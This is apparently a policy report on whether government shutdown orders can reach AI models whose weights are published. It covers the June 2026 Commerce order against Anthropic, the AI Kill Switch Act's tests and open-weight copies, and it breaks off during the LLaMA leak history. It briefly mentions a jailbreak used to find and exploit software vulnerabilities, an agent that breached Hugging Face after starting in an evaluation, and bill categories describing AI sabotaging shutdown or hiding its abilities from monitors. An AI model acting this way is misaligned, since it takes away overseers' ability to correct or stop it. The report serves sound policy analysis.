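# Can a government shutdown order reach an AI model after its weights are published?

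## What does a shutdown order act on, and what changes when weights are published?

A shutdown order is a binding government instruction to stop running an artificial intelligence (AI) model or to cut off access to it. The US Commerce Department in effect issued one in June 2026, when it forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release. In July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns when a model causes catastrophic harm, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

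A shutdown order suits a model that runs only on computers its owner controls. Some developers instead publish the model as a file that anyone can download, and no company can switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The most advanced downloadable models trail the leading proprietary systems by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

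### Weights, inference and who holds the file

A current AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. A computer runs the model on enormous amounts of text, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. When training ends, the developer saves the weights to a file. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes them as billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy of the model.

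Running the finished model is called inference. A computer turns a user's request into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of calculations, and turns the result back into words. This doesn't change the weights. Weights stored on a disk do nothing until someone loads them onto processors and starts inference, so shutting a model down always means getting whoever is running it to stop. The file can be copied perfectly, so a second copy on another continent is the same model.

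The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users reach the model over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user of Anthropic's Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives a reply but never sees the weights or the source code. Because every request passes through its computers, the provider can refuse a customer, block a type of question, replace the model with a repaired version or stop answering altogether.

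An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", although most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that nobody can recall weights after release, because anyone may by then have saved, changed or passed on a copy. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain that standard safety practice assumes a developer can restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release, and that publication permanently removes all three abilities. Their framework is somewhat more credible on this point because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself and has little reason to exaggerate the drawback.

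A model can be both hosted and open-weight. According to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, while continuing to sell access through its own servers. Moonshot could quickly close the paid service, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could still copy and run them indefinitely.

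Storing a copy of a model's weights is easier than running the model. Tse and colleagues note that running the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the people able to misuse a copy of the most capable models are mostly well-resourced. A government would therefore have fewer parties to worry about, but the developer would still have no control over their copies.

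### What an order needs in order to work

A government directs a shutdown order at a legal person, usually a company, because a model cannot have legal duties. A company that disobeys can have to pay a fine or lose a lawsuit. To comply, its managers tell engineers to stop the computers. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill whose text the Office of Rep. Lieu published, works this way. It would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, end users' access, and suspend particular accounts or patterns of use. A provider does each of these things at its own servers.

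A shutdown order works only under three conditions. The government must be able to identify whoever is running the model. That party must be within its jurisdiction, with staff, property or business that a court can reach. The party must also be able to stop the model, which means controlling the machines or accounts through which it runs. An order therefore won't stop a known company in a country that ignores it, or an unidentified user at home. A cooperative developer can comply fully but still can't stop copies running on other people's hardware.

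These conditions apply to each party running a copy. A hosted model has one or a few such parties. Anthropic, for example, offers its models directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Thousands of parties may run an open-weight model, and nobody keeps a register of them.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The government's order to Anthropic was almost fully effective. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter from the government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday. The letter directed it to suspend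 all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, whereas Anthropic called the finding narrow and said other public models could do the same.

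In form, the letter was an "is informed" letter rather than a shutdown order. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses these letters under US export rules to notify a company privately that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. The bureau had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June letter as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Noncompliance would have brought financial and civil penalties, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

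A licence requirement for foreigners became a worldwide shutdown because of the "deemed export" rule. Under that rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, because the requirement also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a Canadian engineer working in Chicago. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and that the order applied immediately. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, within hours.

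Some organisations kept access to a relative of the two models, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had earlier given to roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing. Those that kept it included Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join the programme but lost its invitation. The preview probably stayed available because the government had not explicitly named it, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Anthropic did not publish its criteria, so it seems the company largely decided who kept access. Even when every other condition is met, an order stops only the models it covers, and it can miss a version with a different name.

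Access returned in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote again, allowing a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but he reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model, and reported that it blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

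Whether Commerce had the power to do any of this remains in dispute. The main question is whether answering a foreigner's prompt "exports" anything. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress has been considering a bill to add power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau does not already have it. The letter also restricted foreigners from all countries, but a rule it cited as justification concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

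Commerce's best reply may be that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is weak, because programmers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that such letters, unlike licences, do not need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026). A customer, Legion LegalTech, had sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

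Rozenshtein, who thinks the legal basis is at least plausible, observes that export law fits weights better than it fits access, because the weights are the actual technology. But Anthropic's weights had never left its servers, so the law applied most clearly to something ordinary users did not have. The order was effective because Anthropic controlled those servers.

### The same letter with the weights already public

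If Anthropic had instead put the weights on a public server on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them before the letter arrived. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng as saying that published weights spread around the world in minutes. This is his impression rather than a measurement, but even if the weights spread much more slowly, they could still have gone around the world in three days.

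Anthropic could still have closed its own service that Friday evening, deleted the file from the public server and withheld any improved version. People without a copy would have had more trouble finding one, and customers who relied on Anthropic's computers would have lost access, as they did in reality.

The order would have had little effect on people who already had the file. An American cloud company offering the model would have been easy to identify and well within jurisdiction, but an "is informed" letter binds only the party it informs, so Commerce would have had to write to each such company separately. A laboratory abroad might have been beyond the department's practical reach. A group running the model secretly on its own machines would also have been out of reach, because no official would have known where to send the letter. It is also legally uncertain whether export rules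 would still cover the file, since they exempt some software that is already in wide circulation.

The repair that helped end the dispute would also have failed if the weights had been published. Anthropic could impose its new classifier on every user because every request went through its systems, but someone running a private copy could leave the classifier out. As Tse and colleagues point out, a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream users choose to install it. Publishing Fable 5's weights would also have come close to publishing Mythos 5, because the two share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards. The partial reopening of 26 June, which was limited to a list of approved organisations, depended on someone being able to refuse access to everyone else.

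On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and run on their own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the release a response to Washington. A model can't be built in a day, so the order influenced at most the timing and marketing of the release. The overlap in abilities between models is better documented. Anthropic tested other models on the single exploit in the Amazon report, and all of them reproduced it, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. On 18 June four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether open-weight models with the same capability remained in unrestricted public use (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

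Forrest (2026) warned in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* that action taken after a model's release will not always succeed, particularly if the model is open source or outsiders know its weights.

Publishing a model's weights can weaken three tools that lawmakers have designed for hosted models: revenue tests, shutdown orders and penalties. Revenue tests decide which companies a law covers. The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold at $500 million a year, so it may never cover a developer that gives its weights away and earns little from them. A shutdown order can close the developer's own service while downloaded copies keep running elsewhere. Penalties, which could reach $20 million a day under the same bill, make delay expensive for a company that can obey, but they cannot restore a developer's control over other people's copies, and the people running those copies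 do not pay them.

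## Would a revenue test cover the developer of an open-weight model?

Much of the money from an open-weight model goes to companies other than its developer. The developer could therefore stay below the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold no matter how many people use the model.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be well placed to do so, because House Democrats have elected him to their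 fourth-ranking post.

### The tests in the AI Kill Switch Act

The bill applies only to "covered technology", meaning an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at the going US price of cloud computing. The developer's own spending does not matter, so a company with cheap electricity or its own processors gets no advantage. The bill does not specify the date of the price, so an older model could drop below the threshold if cloud prices fall far enough.

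A company must then meet three requirements to count as a covered entity, according to the text that the Office of Rep. Lieu published:

- It operates the covered technology, or a system that incorporates it.
- It makes the technology available to others "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism".
- Together with its affiliates (companies under the same control), it took at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

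The bill exempts anyone who operates or supplies the technology for personal, academic or non-commercial use only.

None of these requirements concerns who trained the model. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), refers to "covered developers", but the definition describes operators. A developer that uploads its weights to a model hub and runs no service of its own may therefore fall outside the definition, whatever its revenue. Government lawyers could argue that a download is a "similar mechanism", but courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like the items before it. A download is not much like a hosted service, because the developer provides nothing more once the user has the file.

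The revenue test could also delay coverage of new models, even hosted ones. If "such technology" means one particular model, a model released this year earned nothing last year, so the bill cannot cover anyone because of that model until next January. Fable 5, released in June 2026, would have been outside the bill for the rest of that year. If the phrase means all of a company's covered models together, revenue from Anthropic's earlier models would count, and the delay would mostly disappear. This broader reading makes more sense in a bill about emergencies, but the text is ambiguous.

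### An $800 million model that the bill misses

Suppose a developer uses $150 million of computing power to train a model. It publishes the weights under a licence that allows commercial use and earns $80 million a year from its own hosted service. Twelve hosting providers download the weights and sell access as well, earning $60 million each. The model's total revenue is:

$80 million + (12 × $60 million) = $800 million

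The model is covered technology, since $150 million is above the $100 million line. All thirteen companies operate it and offer it as a hosted service. But the bill covers none of them, because even the developer, which earns the most, earns less than a sixth of the $500 million threshold. If the developer had kept the weights private and earned the whole $800 million, the bill would cover it.

Counting affiliates' revenue together makes a difference only if the companies share an owner. One owner would need to control nine of the twelve hosting providers, or the developer and seven providers, to reach $500 million. The developer could also pass the threshold by charging royalties, but it would have to collect about 58% of the hosting providers' combined revenue. A developer that wanted such a large share would probably not give the weights away.

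The $800 million also leaves out companies that download the model and run it for their own staff. They don't offer it to anyone else, so they cannot be covered entities, however much they rely on it.

The result depends on how evenly the hosting business is divided. If a single provider earned $500 million from the model, the bill would cover that provider. The department could then order that provider to stop, while the developer and the smaller providers carried on.

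### Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Meta and the cloud companies

The Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish weights and also sell access through their own services, so they operate their models and offer them to others in the way the bill describes. If a model's training also meets the compute test, whether the bill covers its developer depends on revenue.

The revenue threshold is very high for a recent model. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. If the test applies to each model separately, K3 cannot make Moonshot a covered entity in 2026, because it had no revenue in 2025. For 2027, the department would count K3's sales from July to December 2026. To reach $500 million in those five and a half months, Moonshot would have to earn revenue from K3 alone at an annual rate of about $1.1 billion. Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, would need an annual rate of about $900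 million from that model.

Companies rarely publish revenue for a single model, so the department would often have to ask for it. The bill would let the department subpoena documents and investigate abroad where other laws allow. A Chinese company with few assets in the United States might not answer.

Meta's revenue is well over $100 billion a year, nearly all of it from advertising, and Tech Policy Press lists Meta among the American companies that offer open models. But the bill counts only revenue that Meta "derives" from the covered technology, and it contains no method for deciding how much advertising revenue that includes. If Meta offered a free assistant that kept people in its apps for longer, where they saw more advertisements, the department could attribute part of the advertising revenue to the model, and Meta could reply that advertisers pay for its social networks. A free hosted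 service with hundreds of millions of users could therefore fall outside the bill, even though its owner could switch it off in minutes.

A large cloud company could become a covered entity without training a model. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers and sells access, it operates the technology and offers it as a hosted service. Whether it reaches $500 million again depends on how the department counts revenue. If the department adds up the company's income from every covered model, including proprietary models that the company resells, a big provider could easily reach that amount. If the department counts each model separately, the company would need $500 million from that one open-weight model, more than eight times what each hosting provider earns in the example.

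Renting out computers is probably different. A customer may rent only the processors, load the weights and run the model without the cloud company's involvement. The customer is then the more natural "operator", and the cloud company can argue that it earned its money from computing rather than from the model. The bill could therefore cover one customer's use of a model but not another's use of the same model in the same data centre.

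### Whole-company revenue in California, New York and Congress

California and New York also use a figure of $500 million, but they count all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, whether or not it came from AI. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies its heavier duties to a "large frontier developer". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines this as a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) and that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

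New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing power for training frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state later replaced that test with California's revenue test and delayed enforcement until January 2027. The change removed developers that spend heavily on training but earn little from the "large" group, including many young companies that publish weights.

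In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which used the same $500 million threshold for large developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. They changed the test in its successor, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer needs only $50 million in revenue, but its group must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over 36 months. A "very large" developer needs more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

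The FRONTIER Act has its own shutdown power, which has no revenue test. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and that this power would apply to any "frontier developer". The only criterion for that term is having trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

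The developer in the example would be close to that line. If a rented processor costs $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, $150 million buys about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The table below compares the independent developer with an identical one owned by a group that earns $100 billion a year from other business, with the model assumed to be just over the line.

| Measure | Money that counts | Independent developer | Developer owned by the large group |
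|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | At least $500 million from the technology in the previous year | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and the June 2026 draft | More than $500 million across the group in the previous year | Not "large" | "Large" |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending across the group over 36 months | "Large" only if its AI spending reaches $1 billion | "Large" if the group's AI spending reaches $1 billion |
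| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | None | Covered | Covered |

A test based on whole-company revenue therefore covers Meta but not an independent start-up with an identical model. The California, New York and FRONTIER definitions also leave out hosting providers, because they all depend on having trained a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, can cover a large hosting provider that has trained no models, but it may miss the developer.

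Publishing weights counts as deploying a model under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, because all three define "deploy" to include making a model available for copying. SB 53 also requires frontier developers, whatever their revenue, to publish a basic transparency report when they release a model and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A start-up that publishes a frontier model therefore has these duties, but it is exempt from the more demanding requirement to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

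The two federal bills would conflict if Congress passed both as introduced. Trahan's office describes the FRONTIER Act's emergency power as the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security an overlapping power with different tests, so Congress would have to decide which applies.

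### Why lawmakers use revenue, and the alternatives

The main argument for a revenue test is that compliance costs money. A company with $500 million in revenue can pay for auditors, lawyers and a safety team, while a company of twenty people may not be able to. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to follow the most advanced systems while avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. Revenue is also fairly easy to check. Companies already keep accounts that tax authorities and investors examine, and a company usually knows by January whether it exceeded the threshold in the previous year.

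These advantages are greatest when a law counts all of a company's revenue. They shrink when a law counts only revenue from one technology, as the AI Kill Switch Act does, because somebody must decide how much subscription or advertising revenue to attribute to the model.

The cost argument also applies much better to audits than to shutdowns. Writing a risk framework and hiring outside reviewers can take a small company months, whereas a provider of any size can stop its own servers. The FRONTIER Act makes this distinction, setting financial tests for its audit duties but none for emergency orders. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply the same $500 million test to reporting, to maintaining an off switch and to emergency orders.

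Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities can do so whether or not its developer charges for it. The California legislature acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that it might then need to pass further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

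Some alternatives to a revenue test would cover an open-weight developer more reliably. A compute test applies as soon as training passes the threshold, even if the developer gives the model away. But developers keep getting more ability from less computing power, so a fixed threshold gradually misses capable models. The FRONTIER Act would make this worse, because regulators could raise its thresholds but not lower them.

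A test based on development spending also works when a model is released for free. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses, and a spending test fits that approach. A developer's size then determines its duties even if it earns nothing from the model. But a small team that cheaply modifies someone else's published weights would not be covered, although its version could be the dangerous one.

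Counting users works well for a hosted service, because the provider can see its accounts, but nobody knows how many people use an open-weight model. A model hub can count downloads, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and people can pass on copies without using the hub.

A capability test addresses the concern most directly. Evaluators would check whether a model can, for example, carry out a cyberattack without help, and the law would apply if it could. The test would cover free and paid models equally. It would require trusted evaluators, agreed tests and access to the model before publication, so that the results could inform the decision to release it. The federal government's voluntary review programme could have provided some of this experience, but Tech Policy Press reports that it apparently excludes open-weight models.

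For shutdown orders, the best combination is probably a compute test to determine which developers must submit a model for evaluation, and a capability test to determine which models the government needs the power to shut down. Regulators could still use a revenue test to decide who pays for audits.

### Does deliberate misuse count as a covered incident?

Even a covered entity would not receive an emergency order until the department determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds, all of which must happen outside red-teaming (testing in which experts attack a system to find its flaws) or other structured testing:

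- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down
- conduct of the technology that is "unintended by a developer or operator" and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the technology of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

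These descriptions fit a model that goes wrong by itself, but they fit less well when a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, which is the more obvious danger with published weights.

Suppose a criminal directs a model to attack hospital computers and causes $200 million in damage. If the criminal uses a hosted service, the company running it is the operator and the criminal is only a user. The attack qualifies as a covered incident because neither the developer nor the operator intended it. If the criminal instead downloads the weights and runs the model himself, he is the operator, so the operator did intend the attack.

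Whether the home attack qualifies depends on how the word "or" is read. If it is enough that one party did not intend the conduct, the attack counts, because the developer did not intend it. If the phrase requires that neither party intended the conduct, the attack does not count. The bill might therefore cover an attack through the hosted service but not a home attack, even though the same model could cause the same damage in both.

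The sponsors probably meant to include misuse. Their announcement mentions future incidents in which a model "has insufficient guardrails", and guardrails exist largely to prevent misuse. However, reading "or" to mean "either" would make the loss-of-control category very broad. A user who tricks a chatbot into a task its developer forbids has given it a goal the developer did not intend, even if the task is harmless. A company would then have to report every such trick to the department within 15 days of learning about it. New York's legislators addressed misuse more directly. The original RAISE bill, in the text from the New York State Senate, had a separate clause on harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor". Congress could add a similar clause and state plainly whether misuse counts.

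The bill might not have applied to either incident its sponsors cite. One was the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5, which led to the June order against Anthropic. Nobody died and no one reported $100 million in damage, so only the very broad reading of "loss of control" would include it.

The other was the July breach of Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI's models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent combined OpenAI's GPT with an unreleased model and that the breach began in an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties. The department could reasonably answer that an agent that has broken into another company's computers has left the test, and that one of the models was already on sale, but a company facing an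 emergency order would dispute this. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, raises a similar concern about kill-switch proposals in general, that it remains unclear when a shutdown is justified and what it would switch off.

An attack using a downloaded copy of an open-weight model can also count as a covered incident when no covered entity is responsible. The compute test applies to the model wherever it runs, so the copy can be covered technology. But the bill lets the department send an order only to "the covered entity at issue", and a criminal running a copy at home is not one. If the developer were a covered entity because of its own paid service, the department might order it to close that service, even though the attack did not come from there.

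### What the department could change by rule

In a CNBC interview on 6 August, Lieu said the bill as currently written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them "a difficult problem" because people can take a published model and change whatever they want, so the government can't work with the company to fix it. He did not rule out making such models "part of the alert system" later.

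His statement is a good guide to the bill's effect in practice, but it goes slightly further than the bill's text, which does not exempt open weights. A developer that earned $500 million from its hosted service would be a covered entity even if it had also published the weights, and so would a hosting provider that earned that much.

The department could also extend the bill's coverage. Through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, it would have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the technology's capabilities and "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". Roll Call reports that the agency would also decide which incidents the bill covers, but the clause applies only to the definitions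 of entity and technology, so the department could not use it to settle the question of misuse.

A rule could fix the problem in the $800 million example. The department could add together all the revenue from one model, whoever earns it, and cover every company that sells more than a modest amount of access. It could also replace the revenue test with a capability test, or extend coverage to developers that publish weights for commercial use. With any of these changes, the department would know which companies to contact in an emergency. Covered companies would also have to report incidents, and those reports could become the basis of the alert system that Lieu mentioned. A developer might object that a power to "update" a definition does not include replacing it. The department could answer that the bill's definitions apply "except as otherwise provided", which suggests that Congress expected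 substantial changes.

The exemption for personal, academic and non-commercial use would remain, because the bill makes the rulemaking power subject to it. A developer that published its model's weights under a licence forbidding commercial use could argue that it supplied them only for non-commercial use, even if thousands of people ignored the licence. A developer whose licence allowed commercial use would have a much weaker claim.

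Timing would also limit the rule, because the department would revise its definitions annually and a developer can publish a model on any day. A rule already in force could influence a developer's decision to publish, but one adopted after publication could only add duties for the companies the department can find. The definition would not cover someone running a private copy at home, who neither offers the model to others nor earns revenue from it. Even if the department removed both requirements, it would still not know who that person is.

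## What happens to downloaded copies when a developer is ordered to shut a model down?

Suppose the department gets past these problems, treats Moonshot as a covered entity, and orders it to shut down Kimi K3 after a covered incident. Moonshot could close its own service within minutes, but copies on other people's computers would keep running.

### The four actions in five places

The AI Kill Switch Act lists four actions that an order may include: stopping inference, ending users' access, suspending a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shutting the technology down. Who could carry out these actions depends on where a copy of the model is.

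| Where the copy is | Stop inference | End user access | Suspend particular users | Shut the model down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | Moonshot | Moonshot | Moonshot | Moonshot |
| Model hub | Nothing to stop, if the hub only stores the file | Moonshot or the hub, for new downloads only | The hub, for new downloads only | Moonshot or the hub can delete the file there |
| Another company's servers | That company | That company | That company | That company |
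| Private machine | Its owner | Its owner | Its owner, who may also be the user in question | Its owner |
| Derivative under a new name | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it, for that copy only |

Moonshot could also take milder steps on its own service. The text from Rep. Lieu's office would require the department to consider a graduated system, in which a company might first slow the model down, disable one capability, or move customers who depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

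A model hub mainly stores files. Moonshot could delete its Kimi K3 page there, which would end downloads from that page but wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded. Deleting a file from a hub is not one of the four actions the bill lists, but the bill says an order "may include" those actions, so the department could probably require other proportionate steps.

Other companies that host Kimi K3 could carry out all four actions on their own servers, but an order to Moonshot would not bind them. Whether Moonshot could make them stop depends on its contracts. The licence published with Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets anyone copy, change, redistribute and sell the model, and has no clause for ending that permission or recalling copies. However, a company that sells access to language models, and whose group earns more than $20 million in any 12 months, must sign a separate agreement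 with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. If those agreements allow Moonshot to suspend a host, it could respond to an order by suspending the hosts that signed them. Smaller hosts don't need an agreement, and neither does a company that runs K3 only for its own staff.

The owner of a private machine can stop a model running on it by closing a program. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Monique Bhargava said that businesses are asking AI vendors for shutdown rights because they can't shut down a system that runs elsewhere. Once a business downloads the weights, it can shut down its own copy, but the developer can't, unless it managed to build a switch into the weights before release. Suspending a dangerous user is hardest of all with a downloaded copy, since the person who would have to suspend the user may be that same user.

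A derivative can be in any of these places, under a name that Moonshot did not choose. For example, Qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* offers compressed versions of K3 that store each weight less precisely. The smallest is about 540 gigabytes, roughly a third of the original size, and runs on a single server with eight Nvidia H100 processors and two terabytes of memory. Unsloth's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* is also compressed and comes with instructions for running it on one's own computer. Both have their own pages on Hugging Face, so deleting Moonshot's page would not remove them.

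It is also unclear whether the bill would cover these versions. Compressing a model costs very little, and the bill does not say whether the cost of the original training counts toward the $100 million test for a derivative. The most sensible answer is that it does, since the derivative could not exist without that training. An order would still need to clearly include derivatives, or they could stay available, as Mythos Preview did in June.

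A larger problem is what "shut down such technology" covers, because the bill would require a covered entity to maintain the technical ability to do this even before an incident. If the phrase means every copy of the model, a covered company that had published its weights would be in breach from the start, and the bill would in effect forbid covered companies to publish. If it means only the model as the company itself runs it, Moonshot would comply by being able to close its service. The narrower reading is more likely, because the first item on the same list refers to a covered technology "of such covered entity", and Lieu has said that the bill would not affect open-weight models. But the department should settle the point in its rules, because developers would need to know before deciding whether to publish.

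### Notifying users and proving compliance

An order would also require the covered entity, as soon as practicable, to preserve the weights and telemetry (automatic records of how the system has been used), notify operators and users, and confirm to the department that it had carried out the order. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

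The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

Moonshot could easily withdraw the weights and still preserve them, by deleting the public file and keeping a private copy as evidence. It could preserve telemetry only from its own service, because it has none from anywhere else.

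The duty to notify covers "each operator or user" of the technology, but only "to the extent practicable". Moonshot could email its own customers and the hosts that had signed agreements with it, but it would have much more trouble reaching people who had downloaded the file. According to its *Hub documentation*, Hugging Face can give some paying publishers an anonymised log of each request for their models. From this log, Moonshot could see that a download had happened, but not who had made it. It could also contact Qtum and Unsloth, though neither necessarily knows who uses its version. For everyone else, Moonshot would have to rely on a public announcement, which might persuade some people to stop using the model but might prompt others to save a copy before the mirrors disappeared too.

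Whether Moonshot could truthfully confirm compliance would depend on the wording of the order. If the department told it to close its service and delete its own pages on model hubs, Moonshot could confirm this the same day, but it could never truthfully confirm that it had "shut down Kimi K3" everywhere. An order limited to systems the company controls would sound weaker but be much easier to enforce.

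An audit would face the same limits. Inspectors could examine Moonshot's servers, and anyone could check that a page on a hub had gone. Other hosts would be harder to audit. Featherless, which sells access to Kimi K3, advertises that it keeps no logs of customers' prompts or the model's answers. An inspector could send Featherless a request to find out whether it was still offering the model, but might not be able to reconstruct what customers had done with it. A copy on a private machine need not send telemetry to anyone, and inspectors would need to know where the machine was to examine it on site. Inspectors who had a derivative's weights could compare them with K3's, but if they could see only its answers, they would have more difficulty proving where it came from.

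### What happened when developers withdrew weights

Developers have tried several times to withdraw weights that were already public. None of the following cases involved a shutdown order, so nobody risked a government fine by keeping a copy.

The first prominent case began with a leak in 2023. Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the weights. People using a torrent download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to close. It sent copyright takedown notices, and in March the code-sharing site GitHub removed a program that helped people download the weights. The notices cut off some ways to get the file but did not remove the copies people already had. That month, an independent programmer released software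 that could run the smaller versions on a laptop. In July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

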